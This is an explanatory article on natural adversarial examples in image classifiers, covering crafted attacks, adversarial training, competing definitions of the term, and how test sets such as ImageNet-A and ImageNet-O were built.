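# Natural adversarial examples: ordinary images that deep networks misclassify, and attempts to reduce the errors

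## How image classifiers make mistakes, and what an adversarial example is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, and they are usually right on ordinary test photographs. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that people recognise easily but such a network gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes pictures of a swimming alligator that networks labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

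Natural adversarial examples are named after an older phenomenon, crafted adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has deliberately changed, usually too slightly to see, so that a network misclassifies them. In both cases the network gets an easy picture wrong, often with high confidence. Much of the argument about natural adversarial examples is over whether they have anything else in common with crafted ones.

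### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so each CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

The simplest classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the image by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias. A 2025 lecture from CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course, works through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The scores for "dog" and "ship" are 437.9 and 60.75, so the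 classifier answers "dog", the class with the highest score. (The slide gives 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the bias.)

A deep network stacks many such steps. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, use the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. All the weights and biases together are the network's parameters, usually written as $\theta$.

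A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the form that *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives, up to a sign convention, the probability of class $i$ with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A network's confidence usually means the largest of these probabilities. For the toy image above, the confidence in "dog" is almost exactly 1. That reflects only the large gap between the scores and doesn't guarantee that the picture shows a dog.

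Every possible image can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the answer switches from one class to another. The toy classifier's boundary between "dog" and "ship" is flat, but the shape of a deep network's boundary can be very complicated. A misclassified image lies on the wrong side of a boundary, and researchers want to know, among other things, how far it is from the right side.

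### Loss, gradients and held-back data

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) recommends the cross-entropy loss for classification. With a single correct label $y$, it reduces to $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

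The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training loop in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes a small batch of examples, computes the average gradient over the batch, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

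The same calculation works for the input. If the parameters are held fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel gets brighter or darker. Training doesn't need this gradient, but attackers use it.

A low loss on the training images doesn't show that a network will classify new images well, because a flexible enough model can fit even random labels. Researchers therefore commonly split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as step size, and a test set held back for the final evaluation. Accuracy on the test set estimates how well the network will do on new examples, but only if those examples come from the same distribution as the training data (roughly, the same source with the same mix of contents).

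### The discovery of crafted adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how small a change to an image could produce a wrong answer of their choosing. Write $f(x)$ for the class that a network assigns to image $x$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a wrong label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$, a change to each pixel, that solves

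$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the perturbation and the loss for the label $l$, and searched for a weighting that produced the wrong answer with little distortion.

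Researchers found a misclassified image very close to the original for every network and every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065.

Random changes do far less harm than crafted ones, even when they are much larger, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

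Other networks also misclassified some of the crafted images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Images crafted to make one network fail every time gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The networks had no training images in common, so the weakness cannot be a quirk of one training set, though the smaller changes had only a modest effect on the second network.

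If nearly every test image has a misclassified neighbour, it is puzzling that networks score so well on tests. The paper tentatively suggested that these misclassified inputs, though close to almost any image, are extremely improbable, so a test set rarely or never contains one. If so, an unmodified photograph would hardly ever be an adversarial example by accident.

### The fast gradient sign method

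Szegedy's search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The original image is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, which stay fixed. $J$ is the loss, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The function $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The small number $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

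For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label. That is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

Such small steps can change the classification because their effects add up across many inputs. If a classifier only computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, where $n$ is 3,072, a step of 0.01 shifts the score by about $31m$, as much as moving 31 typical inputs across their whole range from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same arithmetic to apply.

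On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the method made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible. The paper's justification is that MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily.

Even an untrained network can have this weakness. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in convolutional networks with random weights, one gradient step flips a two-class answer with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input, the step is of the order of the image's length as a vector divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is essentially as short as possible. The proof does not cover trained networks. It also assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth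 non-linear functions, which excludes ReLU, the common function that sets negative values to zero.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the altered images with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, but their search for alterations took too much computation for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast method to make new alterations as the network changed, and they gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and on its altered version. Error on altered MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

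Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that later work has mostly kept:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In this formula, $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is a perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, typically all those that change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by applying one of these perturbations to image $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that worst case over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible.

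One training step on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels, and start each image from a random perturbation within the allowed range.
2. Take seven steps that raise the loss, moving each pixel value by 2 each time (on the scale from 0 to 255). After each step, pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original.
3. Feed the altered images to the network in place of the originals, keep the correct labels, and compute the loss.
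4. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters and update them as in ordinary training.

The attack in step 2, called projected gradient descent, is not guaranteed to find the inner maximum. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points, they kept arriving at similar losses, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better.

Ordinary training only has to put each image on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Adversarial training also has to keep that boundary out of a small box around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Some of the small networks in the paper failed at this and gave every image the same label.

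Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under an attack of stated strength. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step version of the attack. An ordinarily trained network in the same paper reached 95.2% clean accuracy. In these early results, protection against the attack came with more mistakes on unaltered images.

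The protection is also limited to the set $\mathcal{S}$. Even a perfect solution would not guarantee that a model correctly classifies a photograph with an unusual pose or setting, because tiny pixel changes cannot turn a typical training image into that photograph.

### ImageNet and distribution shift

Most of the evidence on such photographs comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. Researchers generally use the subset from its annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The subset has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept hidden.

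The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended class. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, and errors at that rate can explain very few of a network's mistakes. Each image also has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so a network can be marked wrong for naming something that is in the picture.

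ImageNet's organisers collected the validation and test images in the same way as the training images and split them at random. A good ImageNet score therefore shows that a network can classify more images of the same kind. Distribution shift occurs when the data a network is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that without strong assumptions about how two distributions are related, there is no reason training on one should help with the other. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ImageNet test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Cameras in the real world also record bad weather and half-hidden objects.

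Hendrycks and colleagues searched for unaltered photographs that ImageNet networks misclassify. They found thousands, and networks they had not used to select the photographs also misclassified most of them.

Researchers disagree about whether networks misclassify these photographs for the same reason as crafted examples. If the only problem is that a decision boundary runs too close to the photographs, an imperceptible change should correct the answer, and adversarial training, which pushes boundaries away from images, should help. If the problem is that the photographs look unlike the training photographs, or that the network relies on something like the background, there is much less reason to expect either result. Some researchers reserve the term "natural adversarial example" for photographs that a tiny change would correct, while others use it for any clear photograph that classifiers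 reliably misclassify.

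## The view that a natural adversarial example is an error a tiny change would correct

The narrower sense of "natural adversarial example" is the older one. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) asked whether adversarial examples occur without anyone crafting them. They looked for the reverse of a crafted example, an image that a network misclassifies but classifies correctly after a tiny change. In one case, a network labelled a photograph of a man as a woman, then labelled it as a man after a change too small to see.

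### The definition and its similarity threshold

Write $y$ for the correct label of an image $x'$ and $f(x')$ for the class that the network assigns. The image is a natural adversarial example if there is a perturbation $\eta'$ for which

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad f(x'+\eta') = y, \qquad S(x'+\eta',\, x') \geq \tau.$$

$S$ measures how similar the two images look, and $\tau$ is the lowest score at which the change still counts as imperceptible. Rozsa and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

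The 2016 paper prints the last condition with the inequality reversed, as $S < \tau$, which would allow only visible changes. *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the same study, prints it correctly.

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, where they also proposed training on difficult altered images known as hard positives. They objected that ordinary pixel distances don't match what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values, yet the picture looks the same.

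PASS therefore starts by finding the shift, rotation and change of perspective that best line up the altered image with the original. It then applies the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two images in small windows. For matching windows $a$ and $b$, its usual form is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

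Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The terms in $\mu$ compare brightness, and the terms in $\sigma$ compare contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and two identical images score 1.

The threshold of 0.95 follows earlier research on the smallest differences in image quality that people notice. It is a convention, and Rozsa and colleagues allow it to vary with the network and the dataset.

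The definition does not require that people find the image easy to classify, although most people would expect it to. It is also relative to a network, so a photograph that two networks both misclassify can be a natural adversarial example for only one of them.

### The fast flipping attribute method

The experiments used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "big nose". Rozsa and colleagues trained a separate network for each attribute on about 160,000 of the images, using a 16-layer convolutional design called VGG.

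Each network produces a single score. Training minimised the squared difference between this score and a target, which was +1 for images labelled as having the attribute and −1 for images labelled as lacking it. A score above zero counts as "present", so the decision boundary is the set of images that score exactly zero. The networks got 9.20% of answers wrong on the test images, a lower error rate than any of the earlier published CelebA results used for comparison.

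To find a small change that flips an answer, they devised the fast flipping attribute method:

1. Feed the image to the network and record its score.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
3. Pick the direction that brings the score towards zero. If the score is positive, this means subtracting a multiple of the gradient, and if the score is negative, it means adding one.
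4. Move the image in that direction, doubling the step each time, until the answer flips.
5. Search within the last step, by repeated halving, for the smallest change that still flips the answer.
6. Round the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and use PASS to check that the altered image is close enough to the original.

The signs in the printed formulas need care. The 2016 paper gives the change as $-w\,\partial f/\partial x$, where $f(x)$ now stands for the score and $w$ for a positive step size. That lowers every score, so an image that already scores below zero would only move further from the boundary. The surrounding text describes something slightly different, inverting the score and passing it back through the network, and this gives

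$$\eta = -w\, f(x)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

When $f(x)$ is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the score rises, as it should. The general formula in the 2018 version lacks the minus sign, so taken literally it would push every score away from zero. Both are presumably misprints, since the searches flipped thousands of answers in each direction.

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount, the method changes each pixel value in proportion to its slope. It also doesn't require the correct label. When there are only two possible answers, switching from the wrong one always corrects the error.

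An invented example shows why a tiny change can be enough to correct an error. A cropped CelebA image has 178 by 218 pixels with three colour values each, or 116,412 values in all. Suppose a network gives a smiling face a score of −0.3 and classifies it as "not smiling" because the score is negative. Suppose also that changing one value by one grey level (one step on the scale from 0 to 255) moves the score by 0.00001 on average. If every value changes by one grey level in whichever direction raises the score, and each value's effect on the score stays constant, the score rises by about 1.16. The new score is about +0.86, so the network classifies the face as "smiling".

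Even that is more than is needed, because changing about 30,000 of the values, roughly a quarter, would bring the score to zero. If the one-level changes were up or down at random, they would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.003.

### How many errors a tiny change corrected

Rozsa and colleagues drew 1,000 face images at random from the networks' training set. Forty networks classified each image, and 3,790 of the 40,000 classifications did not match their labels. The search corrected 72.6% of these errors within the similarity threshold. The finding that "nearly 73%" of misclassified training images are natural adversarial examples refers to this figure, but the figure counts classifications, not images, and several networks can misclassify the same image.

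The choice of threshold makes little difference. Rozsa and colleagues report that 73.3% of the errors were correctable with a looser threshold of 0.9 and 68.5% with a stricter one of 0.99. With no limit on visible change, the figure was 75.0%, so for a quarter of the errors the search found no correction at any distance. The search looked in only one direction from each image, and a small correction may exist in another, so the 72.6% is a minimum.

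They also ran the search on the same networks at an earlier stage, after two epochs of training, and compared the results with those from the fully trained networks. At two epochs there were 2,918 correctable errors. By the end of training:

- 1,639 of them (56%) were still correctable errors.
- 1,048 (36%) had become correct answers.
- 231 (8%) were still wrong, but the search could no longer correct them.

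Another 1,114 correctable errors appeared that had not been on the first list, so the total barely fell, to 2,753.

Rozsa and colleagues found this surprising, because if a tiny change to the image would correct an error, a small adjustment of the parameters should be enough to correct it too. Their later explanation is that a convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so an adjustment that fixes one spot also affects the rest. The same parameters also have to work for about 160,000 faces, and an adjustment that corrects the error on one face may cause errors on others.

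The comparison is a weak test of what longer or different training can do, because it covers only a little more of the same training. The networks finished training after two to ten epochs, depending on the attribute, and the one for "narrow eyes" was already finished at two. The extra training lowered average test error only from 9.78% to 9.20% and removed about a third of the correctable errors.

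### Whether correct answers flip just as easily

In the invented example, the same change would turn a correct answer into a mistake if the face really weren't smiling. So a high rate of errors that a tiny change would correct is interesting only if correct answers are much harder to flip.

The 2018 version gives both rates for three kinds of network: the original 40 networks, 40 networks trained with a softmax loss, and MOON, a single network that predicts all 40 attributes together. It also adds a more thorough search that recomputes the gradient after every small step. All the rates below use the 0.95 threshold.

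| Networks | Search | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate networks, squared loss | One direction | 72.6% | 36.6% |
| 40 separate networks, squared loss | Repeated small steps | 75.3% | 59.7% |
| 40 separate networks, softmax loss | One direction | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| 40 separate networks, softmax loss | Repeated small steps | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| MOON | One direction | 95.0% | 44.0% |
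| MOON | Repeated small steps | 94.6% | 73.8% |

With the better search, most correct answers flip in all three cases. Correct answers are also far more common than errors. For the original networks, the better search flipped roughly 21,600 correct answers and 2,850 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of the answers that a tiny change could flip were correct. Images in these networks are normally a tiny change away from a different answer, so this can't be what distinguishes the errors.

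Wrong answers did flip more often in every row, which Rozsa and colleagues called astonishing. A likely reason is that training pushes every score towards the labelled side, so an image that ends up on the wrong side is often only just across the boundary.

Part of the gap could also come from pooling attributes that differ in how easily they flip. In the separate networks, the searches could flip most images for "big nose" and "young" but none for "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace". If the networks make more of their mistakes on the easily flipped attributes, errors will look more correctable overall even if right and wrong answers flip equally often within each attribute.

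The attributes that resisted flipping don't seem special in themselves, because answers about almost every attribute could be flipped in MOON. A wrong answer about wavy hair can therefore qualify as a natural adversarial example in MOON but not in the separate network, which makes it hard to use the term for a kind of photograph.

Faces with yes-or-no labels are also the easiest case for the definition, because any change that removes the wrong answer produces the right one. When there are many classes, the change has to produce one particular answer, but corrections are still easy to find. *Butterfly Effect* (2017) shows that small perturbations can correct misclassified photographs from ImageNet and from STL-10, a smaller collection. In *Amicable Aid* (2021), a VGG network mistook an otterhound for another breed, the Dandie Dinmont, and an imperceptible change to the image produced the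 right breed with maximum confidence.

In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 grey levels per pixel value. In an ordinarily trained network, such changes could correct every error and flip every correct answer, so the narrower definition of a natural adversarial example covers every misclassified image. In an adversarially trained network, they could correct about 81% of errors and flip about 38% of correct answers, so the definition excludes about 19% of errors.

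A corrected label does not show that the network has recognised the object. *Amicable Aid* also reports much larger perturbations that destroyed the content of the picture and still produced the correct label with maximum confidence.

There is better support for the looser claim that the network represents what is in the picture but puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from a classifier's internal representations. In an adversarially trained network, the reconstructions of misclassified images kept their shapes and visual elements largely intact, and the paper infers that the decision boundaries are at fault. This doesn't show that a tiny change would correct the error, because the image could still be far from the misplaced boundary.

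### Wrong labels in CelebA

The 73% figure has another weakness. An answer counted as an error whenever it disagreed with CelebA's label, and many of those labels are doubtful or wrong.

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the faces. (The co-authors include Günther and Boult, who worked on the facial-attribute papers.) The two people agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on 512 faces for "high cheekbones", 490 for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face", close to the 500 expected from coin tosses. For attributes like these, it is hard to say what would count as a misclassification.

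Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels for the 12 consistent attributes. They judged as wrong 57.4% of the "goatee" labels, 43.4% of the "bald" labels and 39.2% of the labels that implied a beard. Some of these are borderline cases, such as very short facial hair. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) separately found inconsistent labels for hats, beards and eyeglasses.

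If the label is wrong and the network is right, the network's answer is counted as an error, and the "correction" replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Duplicates in CelebA allow a rough estimate of how often labels alone produce errors. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images with the same face, and for every attribute some pairs had contradictory labels. Across the 40 attributes, their counts total 9,490 contradictions in 202,720 comparisons, or 4.7%. When the labels contradict, a network that gives both copies the same answer is marked wrong on one of them, which would produce an error rate of about 2.3%. The networks in the facial-attribute study disagreed with 9.5% of the labels on their 1,000 training images. If the duplicates are typical, contradictory labels could account for about a quarter of that.

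The true share could be larger, because both copies can carry the same wrong label. It could also be smaller, because networks learn and reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, and an answer that matches a wrong label isn't counted as an error. Wu and colleagues saw this with the label "mouth slightly open", where networks trained on the original labels agreed with about 94% of the original test labels but only 85% to 86% of the corrected ones.

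Wrong labels might also explain some of the errors that remained after further training. A network trained on thousands of correctly labelled bald men may well keep classifying a man with hair as not bald, even if he is labelled bald.

Noisy labels don't explain everything, however. CelebA's labels for sex are among its most reliable, with contradictions in only 12 of the 5,068 pairs, so the network probably did make a mistake when it labelled the man as a woman. Noisy labels also don't explain why a tiny change flips so many answers, both right and wrong. Explanations of that come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

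### Camera noise as the correcting change

The facial-attribute papers use natural photographs but compute the corrections. In *Really natural adversarial examples*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) instead pointed a fixed camera at a motionless object and classified successive frames of video, which differed only in the camera's random noise. If a network labels one frame correctly and another wrongly, the difference between the two frames is a change that corrects the error.

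Their first subject was a diatom, a microscopic alga, under a microscope. A network trained to find and identify diatoms mislabelled 33 of 90 frames, taking the genus *Cymbella* for *Cocconeis*. (The paper gives this as a 63% success rate for the natural examples, but 33 out of 90 is 37%.)

They then filmed a ballpoint pen and a whistle with a webcam, 100 frames at a time, and classified the frames with Xception, a network trained on ImageNet. In one sequence, Xception labeled 60% of the frames of the pen "revolver". It labeled some frames of the whistle "cup" or "screw". With a second webcam, it misclassified nearly half of the frames of a pen.

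For comparison, they made adversarial examples from correctly classified frames. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels, succeeded on 69 of the 90 diatom frames. They tested the webcam images with HopSkipJump and two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and all three succeeded every time.

In the microscope experiment, they used the first frame of the video as the original for the natural examples. They measured how much the natural and crafted examples differed from their originals using Euclidean distance (the length of the perturbation) and five measures of image quality, including SSIM. Smaller distances and higher SSIM mean more similar images. Where they used several attacks, the table gives the range.

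| Subject | Distance, natural | Distance, crafted | SSIM, natural | SSIM, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diatom | 6.80 | 2.07 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Pen, first position | 3.89 | 0.69–2.27 | 0.96 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Pen, second position | 3.97 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Whistle | 2.65 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Pen, second webcam | 3.09 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99–1.00 |

By Euclidean distance, the natural cases were further from their originals than the crafted images were in every experiment. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, another of the measures, also indicates larger changes in the natural cases. The crafted images had higher ratios, which mean less noise, although the paper treats lower ratios as better.

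The greater distance, which Pedraza and colleagues present as one of their main findings, follows almost directly from how the two kinds of example arise. An attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, while the size of camera noise depends on the camera and the light. Because the noise also points in a random direction, it has to be much larger than a crafted change to shift the score as far. The distances in the table therefore reflect how noisy the cameras were, not how far the misclassified frames were from the boundary. Those frames were probably very close to it, since random noise was enough to cross it. Running a search like Rozsa's from each misclassified frame would measure that distance directly.

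Whether a change counts as imperceptible also depends heavily on the test. Pedraza and colleagues describe the diatom frames as almost identical to the human eye, yet their SSIM of 0.60 is far below the 0.95 that Rozsa and colleagues require. Aligning the frames first, as PASS does, should make little difference with a fixed camera. The second webcam's frames, at 0.92, would narrowly miss the threshold.

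The experiments show that ordinary camera noise can change a correct answer to a wrong one and back again. They can't show how often this happens, because Pedraza and colleagues searched for suitable spots on the microscope slides and moved the objects in front of the webcam until the answers began to switch back and forth. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample of scenes.

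## The view that any clear photograph which reliably fools classifiers counts

Under the narrower definition, a researcher has to find a small change that corrects the classifier's answer before calling a misclassified photograph a natural adversarial example. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the name for real, unmodified photographs that sharply lower a classifier's accuracy, whether or not such a change exists.

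### A definition with no correcting change

Later papers write this as a set. For a classifier $F$, Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, define the natural adversarial examples as

$$A = \{x \in S : O(x) \neq F(x)\}.$$

$S$ is the set of naturally occurring images that look realistic to people, $F(x)$ is the classifier's answer, and $O(x)$ is the true label. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula and describes $O$ as a "perfect" human classifier.

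Unlike Rozsa's definition, the formula does not require a nearby image that the network classifies correctly, so a photograph qualifies even if the nearest such image is far away. Tao and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that the two definitions can cover the same errors in an ordinarily trained network but not in an adversarially trained one.

Taken literally, the formula covers every mistake on a realistic image. Collins and colleagues accept this and say that natural adversarial samples are "more commonly known as test-time errors". The formula does not require the picture to be clear or a second network to fail on it too. Both conditions come from the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, who checked by hand that each photograph was clear and afterwards tested whether other networks misclassified it.

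Collins and colleagues also list the natural examples as a subset of the crafted ones, but this holds only because their formula for crafted examples allows a perturbation of zero. In the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), Basart, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, instead requires the perturbation to change the network's answer. A perturbation of zero can't do that, so under this formula an unmodified photograph is never a crafted example. The subset relation therefore depends on which formula is used, and it isn't evidence that the two kinds of error have a common cause.

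The reasons for preferring the broader sense are mostly practical. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how badly classifiers can do on pictures that occur in the real world, and nearly all research on adversarial examples used synthetic ones. They also took up an argument by Justin Gilmer and co-authors about security. Real attackers can often submit any image they like, so there is little reason to assume that they will restrict themselves to invisible changes. If networks reliably fail on certain photographs, an attacker can simply imitate those photographs, without computing a gradient or having any access to the network. (This works best for an attacker who would be happy with any mistake. Someone who needs one particular object to pass for another has far fewer photographs to choose from.)

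On this view, "adversarial" refers to the search. A gradient attack searches the small changes to one image for the most damaging one, while Hendrycks and colleagues searched large collections of photographs for the most difficult ones. They call the procedure adversarial filtration and took it from language research, where dataset builders had collected questions that fooled one model and then tested other models on them.

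### How ImageNet-A was built

ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled it as follows:

1. Choose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion among them is a blatant mistake. Mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers is forgivable, but taking a Persian cat for a candle is not. Leave out rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes whose appearance has changed since 2012 ("iPod"), and classes that tend to overlap ("sink" and "medicine cabinet").
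2. Download photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Rely on users' labels and tags for the class.
3. Take ten crops of each photograph and classify them with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. Delete the photograph if the networks get even one crop right.
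4. Delete it as well if either network gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
5. Limit each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 photographs, because a few confusions would otherwise dominate the set.
6. Go through what is left by hand, and keep good-quality photographs that really show the labelled class and no other.

One of the two networks had extra training on only the 200 classes. The other covered all 1,000, but only its scores for the 200 counted. Graduate students checked the photographs over several months, and memorised the classes so that they would notice if a photograph showed two of them.

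The search for dragonflies began with 81,413 iNaturalist photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. If the limit applied to each wrong answer separately, ResNet-50 gave at least 97 different wrong answers for those 1,452 photographs.

The 80 photographs are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, but that isn't the rate at which ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies, since the students could have picked hundreds more. The 11% that passed the filter isn't that rate either. Some of those photographs may have been poor or wrongly labelled, and the filter also removed many real mistakes by deleting any photograph with even one correctly classified crop. ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it is a collection of severe errors from which many of the most common kinds were deliberately removed.

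The 15% rule also removes photographs that the network only narrowly misclassifies. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a Persian cat a probability of 55% for "lynx" and 45% for "Persian cat". A tiny change could easily change the answer, so this is a typical natural adversarial example in the narrower sense, but the rule would exclude it from ImageNet-A. It would probably also have removed Pedraza's webcam frames, which switched between right and wrong answers with the camera's noise. In the remaining photographs, the network gave the right answer a low probability. They may still be close to the decision boundary in pixels, since a crafted change can move a probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

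The score on ImageNet-A is accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first choice among the 200 classes is correct. Ordinary classifiers usually get more than 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Random guessing would get 0.5%.

### ImageNet-O and pictures of unknown things

A classifier in use will also receive images of objects that are not on its list of classes. It can't name them correctly, but it should have low confidence in the label it gives. ImageNet-O tests this with 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes, including "photosphere" (the visible surface of the sun) and "verdigris" (the green coating on old copper).

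To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues started from ImageNet-22K, the much larger collection to which the 1,000 classes belong, and deleted every picture from those classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, kept the pictures that it assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, and selected clear ones by hand. Earlier tests of this kind had used random noise, textures or scenery, some of which a program can recognise as odd from small patches alone. The pictures in ImageNet-22K were collected in the same way as the training images, so they differ from them mainly in the object shown.

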